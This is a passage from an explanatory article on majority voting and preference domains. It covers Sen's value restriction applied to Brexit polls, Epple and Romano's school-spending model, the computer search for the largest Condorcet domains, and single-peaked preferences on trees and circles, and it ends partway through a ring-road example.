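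*Rising inequality and public support for redistribution* (2024) used surveys from 35 countries between 1987 and 2019 and found that support for redistribution tends to rise when inequality does. A rise of 0.055 in the Gini coefficient, about the same as Bulgaria's between 2008 and 2021, was associated with a rise in support of about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Support rose in every income group, and slightly more among the rich, who have nothing to gain from redistribution in Meltzer and Richard's model. In *Inequality and redistributive preferences*, Martín-Legendre, Castellanos-García and Sánchez Santos (2026) studied 88 countries between 1990 and 2018 and found that attitudes depend on a country's income per head and on perceived rather than actual inequality.

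These results are stronger evidence against Meltzer and Richard's assumption that voters are well informed and selfish than against the ordering of voters by income. In the 2024 study, the rich still supported redistribution less than the poor did, even where inequality was high. But an average difference between income groups is a much weaker condition than single-crossing, because it can hold even when many individuals don't fit the ordering. If voters want more redistribution but do not get it, the reason may be how votes are turned into policy, a step that Rothstein's theorem assumes works.

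### Schools: rich and poor against the middle

Ordering voters by income doesn't always make their preferences single-crossing. Meltzer and Richard mention pensioners with large property incomes, who favour taxing wages but not property. These voters may want a high tax on earnings even though they are well off. Philippe De Donder gives conditions under which a Condorcet winner exists even though preferences are single-crossing only within separate groups of voters.

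A different problem arises when people can buy a private alternative to a public service. *Ends against the middle* (Epple and Romano, 1996) analyses majority votes on the quality of such a service. In our example, the five incomes could belong to families voting on how much to spend on public schools. Among families that use these schools, richer ones want to spend more. The family on 150 pays for a private school, so it wants to spend as little as possible on public ones. Ordered from the lowest preferred spending to the highest, the families are now 150, 20, 30, 40, 60. The family in the middle earns 30, which is below the median income. If somebody proposes spending slightly more than that family wants, the families on 40 and 60 vote in favour, and the poorest two and the richest vote against.

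This reversal depends on how demand changes with income. If the tax bill grows faster with income than the demand for good schools, richer users of public schools want to spend less than poorer ones. Families that choose private schools also want low spending, like other rich families, so voters can still be ordered by income. Epple and Romano found that in this case there is always a majority winner and the median earner is decisive.

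When richer users want to spend more, there may be no winner at all, because a rich family might return to the public schools if they were good enough. Suppose three equally large groups of families choose between low, moderate and high spending:

- Poor families want moderate spending, then low, then high.
- Middle-income families want high spending, then moderate, then low.
- Rich families want low spending, which leaves them more money for private school. Their second choice is high spending, which would make the public schools good enough for them. They like moderate spending least, since they would pay for public schools they do not use.

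Under majority rule, moderate spending beats low, high beats moderate, and low beats high. This is a cycle, so by Rothstein's theorem no ordering of the voters makes these preferences single-crossing.

A majority winner is easier to guarantee when families can add to the public service, for instance by paying for extra lessons, instead of having to leave it. In *Public Provision of Private Goods* (1996), Epple and Romano show that one exists in this case under standard assumptions about preferences. They also find that a majority prefers this mixed system both to a purely private one and to a public one that bans private extras.

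## The Brexit options: Sen's value restriction

Majority rule can avoid cycles even when the options have no shared axis and the voters have no common order. In 1966 the economist Amartya Sen published a condition that covers such cases as well as the earlier ones. It applies to three options at a time, so it suits the choice Britain faced in the winter of 2018–19. The country had voted in 2016 to leave the European Union, and the prime minister, Theresa May, had negotiated a withdrawal agreement. Britain could leave with this deal (D), leave with no deal (N), or remain (R).

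Some commentators thought that public opinion on the three options formed a cycle. Kaye (2019), in *Deal > Remain > No-deal > Deal*, constructed one from several polls, in which majorities preferred the deal to remaining, remaining to no deal, and no deal to the deal. But those polls may have differed in their samples and questions, and a majority cycle has to occur within a single group of voters. To look for one, we need a poll that asks each person to rank all three options.

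### Two polls with full rankings

Between 27 November and 4 December 2018, the polling company YouGov asked 20,910 people in Britain for such a ranking and used a statistical model to estimate opinion in the whole country. Leaving out the 12% who did not know, 46% put Remain first, 27% the deal and 27% no deal. YouGov also reported the result of each head-to-head contest, and the shares of the six rankings can be worked out from these figures. For example, Remain beat no deal by 52% to 48%. Since 46% put Remain first, the other 6% who preferred it to no deal must have ranked the options DRN. Because YouGov rounded its figures, each share could be off by a point or so.

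*Brexit and the Condorcet Paradox* (Bayer 2019) gives the six shares directly for a survey by another company, Deltapoll, which pressed undecided people to choose. The names in the table come from an article on VoxEU. Remainers prefer R to N and Brexiteers prefer N to R. Voters of either kind are called soft if they rank the deal first, hard if second and ultra if last.

| Ranking | Name | YouGov | Deltapoll |
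|---|---|---|---|
| RDN | hard Remainer | 38% | 26% |
| RND | ultra Remainer | 8% | 13% |
| DRN | soft Remainer | 6% | 9% |
| DNR | soft Brexiteer | 21% | 24% |
| NDR | hard Brexiteer | 23% | 23% |
| NRD | ultra Brexiteer | 4% | 5% |

Neither poll contains a cycle. In YouGov's, the deal beat no deal by 65% to 35%, and Remain led the deal by a fraction well within the margin of error, with both rounding to 50%. In Deltapoll's, the deal beat Remain by 56% to 44% and no deal by 59% to 41%, and no deal beat Remain by 52% to 48%. So both polls contradict Kaye's claim that a majority preferred no deal to the deal. In YouGov's model, all 632 constituencies in Britain also had a Condorcet winner. Adding up its figures for each party's seats gives 370 constituencies for the deal and 262 for Remain.

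The result cannot always be determined without full rankings. About 60% of Deltapoll's sample had a clear preference before anyone pressed them for one, and for this group Bayer found only the share of people who ranked each option in each position.

| Option | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remain | 45% | 14% | 41% |
| Deal | 29% | 53% | 18% |
| No deal | 26% | 33% | 41% |

Bayer thinks that Remain was probably the Condorcet winner in this group, but these shares are not enough to establish that. If 24% of the group ranked the options NDR, the other five shares follow, and the deal beats both Remain and no deal. If only 14% did, the others must be 39% RDN, 6% RND, 2% DRN, 27% DNR and 12% NRD. Remain then beats the deal, the deal beats no deal, and no deal beats Remain.

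### Sen's condition

Value restriction, as before, means that every three options include one that voters never put first, never put second or never put third. The option and the place may differ from one set of three to the next. Sen (1966), in *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions*, proved that the majority relation is then transitive, provided that the number of voters is odd. (This is the version for rankings without ties.)

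The proof starts from the earlier argument about overlapping majorities, which showed that a cycle needs either all three of Condorcet's rankings (abc, bca and cab) or all three of their reversals (cba, acb and bac). Within each trio, every option is first once, second once and third once. So if there is an option that no voter puts in a particular place, one ranking in each trio has no voters, and neither cycle can occur. The same reasoning applies to every three options, so no three form a cycle, and a majority relation with no ties and no such cycles is transitive.

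*A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions* (Elsholtz and List, 2005) shows that the converse of one step also holds. Any ranking from the first trio and any from the second agree on the place of exactly one option. For example, abc and acb both put a first, abc and cba both put b second, and abc and bac both put c third. There are nine such pairs, one for each of the nine ways to match an option with a place. So if voters hold at most two rankings from each trio, at least one option has a place where no voter puts it, and the preferences are value-restricted.

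Single-peaked preferences are a special case of value restriction, because no voter ranks the middle one of any three options on the axis last. Single-caved preferences are the mirror image. Each voter has a least favourite point on a shared axis and likes options more the further they lie from it on either side, so no voter ranks the middle one of any three first. The committee member who thought a small interest rate cut worse than either a large one or none had single-caved preferences, which contributed to a cycle only because her colleagues had different ones.

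An option is never second if each voter ranks it either above both of the others or below both. This would be true of Remain if everyone cared first about whether to leave and only then about how. In 1964 the economist Ken-ichi Inada studied this pattern, which he called separability into two groups, along with single-caved preferences.

Single-crossing preferences are also value-restricted. Any three voters from a single-crossing line also have single-crossing preferences, so their majority relation is transitive by Rothstein's theorem. They therefore cannot hold the three rankings of either trio.

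Value restriction fails in both Brexit polls because all six rankings occur. Two patterns come closest to holding. One is that nobody ranks the deal last, which would make preferences single-peaked with the deal in the middle. The other is that nobody ranks Remain second, which would split voters cleanly into Leave and Remain. In YouGov's poll, 12% broke the first pattern and 10% the second. In Deltapoll's, 18% and 14% did. The division into Leave and Remain therefore described opinion at least as well as the line from Remain through the deal to no deal. Neither described it well enough for Sen's theorem to apply, because even one voter with the wrong ranking can violate value restriction.

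A March 2019 survey of over 5,000 voters (Staiger, Pagel and Cooper 2019, *A no deal Brexit is not the wish of the country*) added a fourth option, a softer Brexit inside the EU's customs union or single market. Pagel reports in *The crazy polling of Soft Brexit* that the softer Brexit narrowly won its head-to-head contests, Remain beat the deal and no deal, and no deal lost to everything. The majority relation was therefore transitive. The alternative vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, would still have eliminated the softer Brexit first.

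The public data on this survey, in What UK Thinks' *In order of what you want to happen, how would you rank* (2019), give the share of people who put each option in each place, but not the share who gave each full ranking. At least 14% put each option first and at least 5% put it last. An option ranked first of the four is also first among any three that include it, and the same holds for last, so among any three options each is first for some people and last for others. Preferences could therefore be value-restricted only if every three options included one that nobody put in the middle, which is very unlikely with 5,000 people.

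### What is necessary

The Brexit polls avoided a cycle even though they violated value restriction, so a particular profile can avoid a cycle without satisfying the condition. *A counter example to the theorems of social preference transitivity* (Hou, 2022) gives a simpler case. Three voters rank the options abc, one ranks them bca and one ranks them cab. Value restriction fails because all of Condorcet's rankings are present, but the three voters who agree are a majority, so the group's ranking is abc.

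Hou first presented this as an exception to theorems showing that value restriction is necessary. In a second paper, *Conditions for Social Preference Transitivity When Cycle Involved and A Ô-Î Framework* (2022), Hou accepted that those theorems concern which rankings voters may hold and allow any number of voters to hold each one. With the same three rankings, another committee could have two voters with abc, two with bca and one with cab, and its majority relation would be a cycle.

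Value restriction is necessary to guarantee that an odd number of voters will not produce a majority cycle. If a set of permitted rankings is not value-restricted for some three options, then by Elsholtz and List's argument it allows all three rankings of one of the trios. Three voters who hold one each produce a cycle, and so does any larger odd number of voters divided among the three as equally as possible. A set of rankings is therefore a Condorcet domain, one from which an odd number of voters can never produce a majority cycle, if and only if it is value-restricted. For three options, such a set can contain at most four of the six rankings. Finding the maximum for more options is much harder.

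Elsholtz and List call a condition simple if it depends only on which rankings occur in a profile and not on how many voters hold each. They suggest that value restriction is the most general simple condition that rules out cycles. If so, any more general condition must also depend on how many voters hold each ranking.

### Cancelling opposite rankings

A voter who ranks the options abc and another who ranks them cba cancel each other out in every pairwise vote. We can therefore remove such pairs, without changing any margin, until no two opposite rankings remain. Scott Feld and Bernard Grofman used this idea in the 1980s to weaken the older conditions. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues later introduced the term "net value restriction" for the requirement that the remaining rankings satisfy Sen's condition.

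Let p be the number of voters who rank the options abc minus the number who rank them cba. Let q be the number for bca minus the number for acb, and r the number for cab minus the number for bac. The margins in the three votes are then:

- a over b: p − q + r
- b over c: p + q − r
- c over a: q + r − p

A cycle occurs in this direction if all three margins are positive, which means that each of p, q and r is smaller than the sum of the other two. Adding any two of the margins shows that p, q and r must then all be positive. So the cycle occurs exactly when p, q and r could be the side lengths of a triangle. For the opposite cycle, the same must be true of −p, −q and −r. Elsholtz and List prove an equivalent result, a version of one by Miller.

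In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, p is 15, q is 17 and r is 8. Each number is less than the sum of the other two, so the majority cycles. In Hou's example the numbers are 3, 1 and 1, and there is no cycle because 3 is greater than 1 plus 1. A profile therefore avoids a cycle if its net rankings do not include a whole trio, which is net value restriction. It also avoids one if they include a trio but one ranking in it has a net count at least as large as the other two combined.

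The Brexit polls escaped in the first way.

| Net ranking | Opposite ranking | YouGov | Deltapoll |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDN | NDR | 38 − 23 = 15 | 26 − 23 = 3 |
| DNR | RND | 21 − 8 = 13 | 24 − 13 = 11 |
| DRN | NRD | 6 − 4 = 2 | 9 − 5 = 4 |

None of the three net rankings puts the deal last. Each ranking with the deal last is the reverse of one with the deal first, and in both polls more people held the one with the deal first. The rankings that remain after opposite ones cancel are single-peaked with the deal in the middle, although more than a tenth of the voters did not fit that pattern.

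A small change of opinion can break net value restriction. If 3% of the people in YouGov's poll had moved from DRN to DNR, no deal would have beaten Remain by 51% to 49%. The net rankings would have become RDN, DNR and NRD, which are a Condorcet trio. Provided that Remain kept its tiny lead over the deal, the majority would have preferred Remain to the deal, the deal to no deal, and no deal to Remain. A few months earlier, an article in Sceptical Scot (2018) had illustrated this danger with invented figures, in which a 3% shift between two rankings also replaced a Condorcet winner with a cycle.

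### When voters are indifferent

When voters may rank options equally, Sen's theorem requires the number of "concerned" voters to be odd. Duncan Black overlooked this in a 1958 book, where he required only that the total number of voters be odd. In Mintz-Woo's counterexample, one voter ranks the options bac, another ranks them acb, and a third is indifferent among all three and so does not count as concerned. Their preferences are single-peaked with a in the middle. But b ties with both a and c, while a beats c by two votes to none, so the majority relation is not transitive.

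In 1969 Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik worked out which sets of rankings are safe for any number of voters, odd or even, when ties are allowed. They distinguished two things a group might want. One is a best option in every subset, meaning an option that loses to no other in the subset, though it may tie. The other, more demanding, is a majority relation that is fully transitive, including its ties. Their answer uses three conditions, each of which applies to three options at a time:

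- Value restriction: leaving aside unconcerned voters, there is an option that is never best, one that is never worst, or one that is never in the middle.
- Limited agreement: there are two options, x and y, such that every voter finds x at least as good as y.
- Extremal restriction: if any voter prefers x to y and y to z, then everyone who prefers z to x also prefers z to y and y to x. This must hold whichever of the three options we call x, y and z.

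Every subset is certain to have a best option if and only if every three options satisfy at least one of these conditions. The majority relation is certain to be fully transitive if and only if every three options satisfy extremal restriction. If no voter ranks two options equally, value restriction alone is necessary and sufficient for a best option. It does not guarantee full transitivity, because an even number of voters can still produce ties in the majority vote, like those in Mintz-Woo's example.

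To see why limited agreement works, suppose everyone finds the deal at least as good as no deal. Anyone who prefers no deal to Remain must then also prefer the deal to Remain, and anyone who prefers Remain to the deal must also prefer Remain to no deal. So if Remain loses to no deal, it also loses to the deal, which rules out a cycle.

Extremal restriction combines three patterns from a list that Inada published in the same year. Under "dichotomous" preferences, each voter sorts the three options into at most two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. One option then beats another if more voters accept it, and comparing totals cannot produce a cycle. Under "echoic" preferences, if somebody ranks the options xyz, nobody prefers z to x. Under "antagonistic" preferences, if somebody ranks them xyz, everyone else either shares that ranking, reverses it or is indifferent between x and z.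 Inada's list also includes value restriction and a stricter relative of limited agreement, which he called "taboo" preferences. Both require an odd number of voters.

### How much of the House of Lords to elect

Preferences over options on a numbered scale are not always single-peaked. In February 2003 and March 2007, the House of Commons voted on what share of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, should be elected rather than appointed. MPs voted for or against each share separately.

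| Elected share | 2003, for–against | 2007, for–against |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 245–323 | 196–375 |
| 50% | no count | 155–418 |
| 60% | 253–316 | 178–392 |
| 80% | 281–284 | 305–267 |
| 100% | 272–289 | 337–224 |

In 2003 the Commons rejected every option for the elected share of the House of Lords, turning down 20%, 40% and 50% without a count. In 2007 it approved both 80% and 100%. Support that year was lowest for an equal mix of elected and appointed members and higher at both ends of the scale.

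This dip could appear even if every MP's preferences were single-peaked. The totals would dip in the middle if some MPs wanted no elected members, others wanted only elected members, and each voted only for shares close to her favourite. The votes also cannot show a majority cycle, because they were not pairwise contests. Records of how individual MPs voted would be better evidence. An MP who supported both 0% and 100% but opposed the shares in between would not have single-peaked preferences on this scale, if she voted sincerely. But sincerity is doubtful, because opponents of reform had a reason to back a fully elected chamber, hoping the plan would then fail.

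A valley is plausible. Some MPs may have thought a mixed chamber worse than either pure one because it would have two classes of members, only one of which could claim to speak for voters. Let A be an appointed chamber, M a mixed one and E an elected one. Suppose that MPs who favour appointment rank the options AME or AEM, and that everyone else ranks them MEA or EMA. Each option is last for somebody, so these preferences are not single-peaked on any axis. They are not single-crossing either. The MPs on each side of the dispute over appointment disagree about M and E, so no ordering of the MPs has only one switch on appointment and only one between M and E. But A is never second, so majority rule cannot produce a cycle if the number of MPs is odd.

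Majority rule is no longer guaranteed to avoid a cycle if some MPs want a mixed chamber but would rather keep an appointed one than have a fully elected one. Their ranking, MAE, completes a Condorcet trio with AEM and EMA. If all MPs are split equally among these three rankings, an appointed chamber beats an elected one, an elected one beats a mixed one, and a mixed one beats an appointed one.

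## The computer search for large sets of rankings without cycles

Condorcet domains are the value-restricted sets of rankings, in which one of any three options is never ranked first, never second or never last among the three. Mathematicians call each such restriction a never condition. With four options there are four sets of three, and a ranking has to satisfy a never condition for each of them. Some combinations of conditions allow many more rankings than others, and for almost fifty years mathematicians have been looking for those that allow the most.

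A Condorcet domain is maximal if adding any other ranking would make a cycle possible. It is maximum if no Condorcet domain for the same number of options contains more rankings. In *Maximal Condorcet domains. A further progress report* (2024), Clemens Puppe and Arkadii Slinko mention maximal domains that contain only four rankings, however many options there are.

### Nine rankings of four options

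Single-peaked rankings on the axis 1, 2, 3, 4 satisfy four never conditions. Option 2 is never last among 1, 2 and 3 or among 1, 2 and 4, and option 3 is never last among 1, 3 and 4 or among 2, 3 and 4. Eight rankings meet all four conditions.

In the 1990s Peter Fishburn found a choice of conditions that leaves nine rankings of four options. In his alternating scheme, the options are numbered, and the middle-numbered option in each set of three is never ranked last of the three if its number is odd and never first if it is even. For four options, this keeps both conditions on option 3 but changes those on option 2 from "never last" to "never first".

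We can find the permitted rankings by splitting voters according to whether they prefer 1 or 2. If a voter prefers 1 to 2, option 2 cannot be first in either of its sets, so only the conditions on option 3 matter. She meets those if she prefers 3 to 4, which allows six rankings: 1234, 1324, 1342, 3124, 3142 and 3412. If she prefers 4 to 3, she must put 3 above both 1 and 2, so her ranking is 4312. A voter who prefers 2 to 1 must put both 3 and 4 above 2, which leaves 3421 and 4321.

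To check one set of three, we delete the fourth option from each ranking.

| Ranking | Without 4 | Without 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 123 | 234 |
| 1324 | 132 | 324 |
| 1342 | 132 | 342 |
| 3124 | 312 | 324 |
| 3142 | 312 | 342 |
| 3412 | 312 | 342 |
| 4312 | 312 | 432 |
| 3421 | 321 | 342 |
| 4321 | 321 | 432 |

Option 2 is never first in the second column, and option 3 is never last in the third. Each column contains four different rankings, the most that three options allow without cycles.

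### How fast the maximum grows

By the 1970s researchers knew several kinds of Condorcet domain with 2^(m−1) rankings of m options, the same number as the single-peaked domain, but none larger. Johnson conjectured in 1978 that none existed. Abello and Johnson disproved this in 1984, though they exceeded the conjectured maximum by only a constant number of rankings. John Craven, unaware of their work, made the same conjecture in 1992, and Fishburn answered it with a counterexample for five options, as Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2026) recount in *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*. The alternating scheme followed. Its domains grow roughly in proportion to m × 2^m, so their lead over single-peaked domains widens as options are added.

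Fishburn (1996), in *Acyclic sets of linear orders*, also described a replacement scheme, which first gives a larger domain than the alternating scheme at 16 or fewer options. It replaces one option x in a Condorcet domain with a block containing all the options of a second Condorcet domain, in any order that the second domain permits. Any three options from the block satisfy a never condition because the second domain does. If at most one of the three is from the block, the first domain supplies the condition, with x in place of any block option. If two are from the block, the third is above both or below both, so it is never second.

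The size of the new domain is the product of the two old sizes. For example, Fishburn's alternating scheme gives 222 rankings for eight options and 488 for nine. Combining these two domains gives 16 options, because x disappears, and 222 × 488 = 108,336 rankings. The alternating scheme alone gives 105,884 rankings for 16 options.

Each replacement multiplies the number of rankings by a fixed factor, so the maximum grows at least exponentially with the number of options. Ran Raz proved in *VC-dimension of sets of permutations* (2000) that it also grows at most exponentially. There is a constant C such that no Condorcet domain on m options has more than C^m rankings. His proof assumes only that no three options appear in all six possible orders, so the bound would hold even if voters could use five of the six orders for every three options. The number of all possible rankings grows faster than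 any exponential, so a group that rules out cycles in advance must forbid almost every ranking when there are many options.

Raz did not give a value for C. In *Acyclic sets of linear orders: A progress report* (2002), Fishburn conjectured an inequality between the maximum sizes for different numbers of options. If true, it would limit long-run growth to a factor of about 2.591 per option, based on the maximum of 45 for six options. Using the maximum for eight options, which was not known at the time, lowers the limit to about 2.46.

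### Gluing two domains together

A direct search quickly becomes impractical as the number of options grows. We can renumber the options so that a domain contains the ranking 1, 2, 3 and so on, which leaves six possible never conditions for each set of three, as Zhou and Markström (2025) explain in *An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains*. Eight options contain 56 sets of three, so there are 6^56 combinations, a 44-digit number. Many of them are equivalent or can be discarded early, and Leedham-Green, Markström and Riis (2023), in *The Largest Condorcet Domains on 8 Alternatives*, used a supercomputer in Umeå, Sweden, to find the largest domain for eight options. It has 224 rankings, two more than Fishburn's scheme gives, and is the only domain of that size apart from renumbered copies.

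Nobody knows the exact maximum size of a domain for nine or more options. Zhou and Riis (2023) found new records for 10 and 11 options in *A heuristic search algorithm for discovering large Condorcet domains*, using a search that chose promising branches from a database of smaller cases. In January 2026 Karpov and colleagues published larger domains for every number of options from 9 to 20. They noticed that the maximum domains for four to eight options contain two large, overlapping copies of the same smaller domain, each leaving out a different option. Their program therefore builds a domain by joining two such copies.

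For example, Fishburn's nine rankings of four options can be built from the three-option domain in which the middle option is never last. We apply this domain to options 1, 3 and 4 and again to 2, 3 and 4, so 3 is never last in either set. Two sets of three still lack a condition, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}. If 2 is never last in both, the result is the eight single-peaked rankings, and if 2 is never first in both, it is Fishburn's nine. If 2 is never last in one set and never first in the other, seven or three rankings remain, depending on which set has which condition.

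With more options, the two copies must also agree wherever they overlap, and the program discards pairs that do not. From eight options to nine, a compatible pair determines the conditions on 77 of the 84 sets of three. For the other seven, the program tries "never first" and "never last" conditions one at a time, backtracking as soon as some three options can no longer appear in four different orders. It then counts the rankings in each completed domain and uses the largest domains to build the next size up. Karpov and colleagues ran the searches on a few thousand processor cores and stopped at 20 options because each search was taking several days.

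| Options | Single-peaked | Alternating scheme | Largest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 32 | 45 | 45 |
| 8 | 128 | 222 | 224 |
| 9 | 256 | 488 | 492 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,069 | 1,104 |
| 12 | 2,048 | 5,034 | 5,520 |
| 16 | 32,768 | 105,884 | 131,536 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 2,115,186 | 3,155,366 |

As of December 2026, these appear to be the largest known domains. The one for 20 options has six times as many rankings as the single-peaked domain, but it contains only about one in 770 billion possible rankings. Under the replacement scheme, every 19 further options multiply its size by at least 3,155,366. The long-run growth factor is therefore at least the 19th root of that number, about 2.198139 per option. The previous best figure was 2.1973, from the same four researchers' *Coherent domains and improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (2025).

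Some of the new domains may not be the largest possible. From three to eight options, the known maximum size is 4 × 5^((m−3)/2), rounded up, where m is the number of options. For nine options this formula gives 500, but the search found 492, so either the pattern breaks at nine or the search missed a larger domain. Karpov and colleagues also report that their domains lose all their symmetry from 14 options on, which they take as a possible sign that the search is no longer finding the maximum.

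### What the largest domains exclude

In the maximum domain for eight options, only four options are ever ranked first, and only the other four are ever ranked last. In the record domains for 20 options, at most six are ever ranked first. A committee choosing among 20 designs could rely on such a domain only if it knew beforehand that at least 14 of them would be nobody's favourite. The single-peaked domain allows any option to be ranked first, although only the two ends of the axis can be ranked last.

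Puppe (2016), in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*, proved that single-peakedness is the only way to combine three kinds of freedom in a Condorcet domain:

- Richness: every option comes first in at least one ranking.
- Connectedness: we can get from any ranking in the domain to any other by swapping neighbouring options, without leaving the domain on the way.
- Opposites: the domain contains some ranking and its exact reverse.

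The set of all single-peaked rankings on an axis meets all three conditions, and every Condorcet domain that meets them is single-peaked. These domains therefore have at most 2^(m−1) rankings, so Johnson's conjecture is true of them.

Dropping any one condition allows other domains. Fishburn's nine rankings are connected and include 1234 and 4321, but option 2 is never first. Without connectedness, voters may split into one camp that ranks a and b above c and d and another that does the reverse, with each pair in either order. This gives eight rankings in which every option is sometimes first, but a voter cannot move between camps by single swaps without passing through forbidden rankings. Without opposites, a domain may consist of abcd, bacd, bcad, cbad, bcda, bdca, cbda and dbca. Only a and d are ever last, so any axis must have them at its ends, but no such axis fits both abcd and bdca.

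The record domains are not rich, and none of them contains both a ranking and its reverse. In the record domain for 19 options, no two rankings are more than 106 swaps apart, while a ranking and its reverse would be 171 swaps apart.

How much this matters depends on why a group wants a large domain. If it wants to let voters favour any option and move gradually between opposite opinions, Puppe's theorem is a good argument for assuming single-peakedness. But the theorem does not show that real preferences are single-peaked, and Puppe calls the evidence on that mixed. The alternating scheme's conditions depend on whether an option's number is odd or even, and it is hard to see why voters' preferences would follow that pattern.

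### Connected domains and medians

Li (2025), in *Equivalence of Connected and Peak-Pit Maximal Condorcet Domains*, proved that a maximal domain is connected exactly when every three options satisfy a "never first" or a "never last" condition. In that case, there is a route between any two rankings in the domain that swaps no pair of options twice. Such routes make it easier to check whether a voting rule is strategyproof, because if no voter can gain by swapping two neighbouring options in her reported ranking, then no voter can gain by a bigger lie.

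When two of three voters agree about a pair of options, the majority ranking agrees with them. It therefore lies between any two of the voters, meaning that it differs from either one only on pairs about which those two disagree. If the voters' rankings come from a maximal domain, the majority ranking also belongs to that domain. For example, voters who rank the options 1234, 4312 and 3421 produce the majority ranking 3412, which is another of Fishburn's nine rankings.

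We can draw such a domain as a network, with a line between two rankings whenever no other ranking in the domain lies between them. This network is a median graph, meaning that any three rankings have exactly one median, a ranking that lies on a shortest route between each two of them. *Coxeter Condorcet Domains* (Gao and Peng, 2026) determines when two domains have the same graph, and gives a shorter and more general proof of the link between connectedness and never conditions. The paper also considers connected domains that contain every majority ranking they can produce. It proves that if each ranking in such a domain has at least one voter, any way of breaking ties that yields a ranking yields one in the domain.

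### Size and diversity

A domain may contain many rankings that are all much alike. Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains*, therefore measure how far a voter with a random ranking would have to compromise. They count the swaps of neighbouring options that separate her ranking from the nearest one in the domain, and average this over all possible rankings. With A for this average, a domain's outer diversity is

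1 − 4A / (m(m − 1)).

A domain with one ranking scores 0, and the set of all rankings scores 1.

For eight options, the maximum domain scores 0.435 and the single-peaked domain 0.432, although the first has 224 rankings and the second 128. In both, a random voter's ranking is on average about eight swaps from the nearest permitted one. The "caterpillar" domain, which also has 128 rankings, scores 0.613, with an average distance of 5.4 swaps. To form a ranking in this domain, a voter takes the options in a fixed order and puts each one in either the highest or the lowest place still free. Of any three options, the one she places earliest ends up above or below both of the others, never between them. Any option can be ranked first or last. The domain also includes opposite rankings, so by Puppe's theorem it cannot be connected.

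*Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) also finds the caterpillar domain to be the most diverse, but it measures diversity by how hard it is to sort a domain's rankings into a few clusters of similar ones. Outer diversity treats all rankings as equally likely, but they are not equally likely in a real electorate, so a high score does not mean that a domain would suit actual voters.

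Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, calculated the score of all 256,895 maximal Condorcet domains for six options, counting renumbered copies as one. The score correlated more strongly with the number of "never second" conditions (0.714) than with size (0.345). Fishburn's domain, the largest with 45 rankings, scored 0.538, while the caterpillar domain, with 32 rankings, scored highest at 0.649. As the number of options grows, the caterpillar domain's score approaches one half and the score of single-crossing domains approaches zero. The single-peaked domain's score also seems to approach zero, though nobody has proved it.

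## Siting public facilities: preferences on trees and circles

Suppose a town is choosing a site for its first library, and each resident wants it near her home. If every site lies on one road, the sites form an axis, preferences are single-peaked and the median resident's favourite wins. Most towns have several roads, which form a tree if the network has no loops. A ring road forms a circle. We can define single-peaked preferences on both, but they guarantee a Condorcet winner only on a tree.

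### A road network without loops

On a tree there is only one route between any two sites. The French economist Gabrielle Demange defined single-peakedness for this case in 1982. A ranking is single-peaked on a tree if the voter likes sites less and less along every route that leads away from her favourite. The "no valley" and "no gaps" versions also apply on trees. "No valley" means that if a site lies on the route between two others, she never ranks it last of the three. "No gaps" means that her k best sites are connected for every k.

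Roads from sites a, b and c meet at a junction, site x, and another site, d, lies beyond c. Of nine residents, two like a best, two b, one x, one c and three d. Between neighbouring sites, each resident votes for the one closer to her favourite. So x beats a and b by seven votes to two each, and c by five to four, while c beats d by six to three. Site x is the Condorcet winner, although only one resident likes it best.

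Demange proved that there is always a Condorcet winner if the number of voters is odd. The proof, as Elkind and colleagues present it, draws an arrow between each pair of neighbouring sites, pointing to the one that the majority prefers. If we start at any site and follow the arrows, we can never revisit a site, because each arrow points only one way and a tree has no loops. The walk must therefore end at a site w that beats all its neighbours. For any site z that is not a neighbour of w, let y be the first site on the route from w to z. A majority prefers w to y. Each voter in this majority must prefer y to z, since otherwise she would rank y below sites on both sides of it. So the same majority prefers w to z. With an even number of voters, a similar argument gives a site that may tie but cannot lose.

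The town can find the winner from the residents' favourite sites alone, and no resident gains by misreporting hers. Suppose the winner is w and a resident's favourite lies along one of the roads out of w. The sites in that direction have fewer than half of the favourites, even counting hers. Naming a different site cannot raise that number, so the winner either stays at w or moves to a site she likes less, because she can reach it only by passing w. In 1994 Danilov characterised all the strategyproof rules for trees as medians with phantom votes, like Moulin's rules for the line.

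Demange also showed that if voters may hold any ranking in addition to all those that are single-peaked on a given tree, some profile has no Condorcet winner.

### Cycles below the winner

Suppose three roads lead from x to a, b and c, and three residents rank the sites axbc, bxca and cxab. As with the bridge designs in the first section, everyone's second choice wins, but the other three options form a cycle: majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Any tree that is not a single path has a junction with at least three neighbours, where such a cycle can occur. Demange concluded that only a path guarantees a transitive majority relation.

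However, such a cycle cannot arise if residents care only about distance and no two distances are equal. Of any three sites around a junction, let a be the one nearest to it. Residents on a's road are closer to a than to either of the others. Everyone else must pass the junction to reach a and at least one other site, and a is the closer of those two. Nobody therefore ranks a last, so the preferences are value-restricted and the majority relation is transitive. A cycle requires residents who care about something else, such as parking or buses, when the library is not on their own road.

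Single-peakedness on a tree allows this, and it can be a very weak restriction. On a star, where every other site is joined directly to the centre, a ranking is single-peaked if and only if the centre comes first or second. With ten sites, 725,760 rankings meet this condition, which is a fifth of all possible rankings. On a line, only 512 rankings are single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues suggest a less extreme tree for politics, in which moderate parties have a clear left-to-right order and each end splits into several branches. Voters could then disagree about whether an environmental party is further left than a party focused on women's rights.

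### Ring roads and daily schedules

Peters and Lackner (2020), in *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Circle*, studied options arranged in a ring, such as locations along a ring road, airport sites at the edge of a city, or starting times on a 24-hour clock. A ranking is single-peaked on a circle if we can cut the circle and lay it out as a line on which the ranking is single-peaked. The cut may be in a different place for each voter.

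On a circle, distance alone can produce Condorcet's paradox. This happens, for example, on a 12 km ring road marked like a clock face, with possible sites at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock and residents at 1, 5 and 9 o'clock.

| Resident | Km to site 12 | Km to site 4 | Km to site 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at 1 o'clock | 1 | 3 | 5 |
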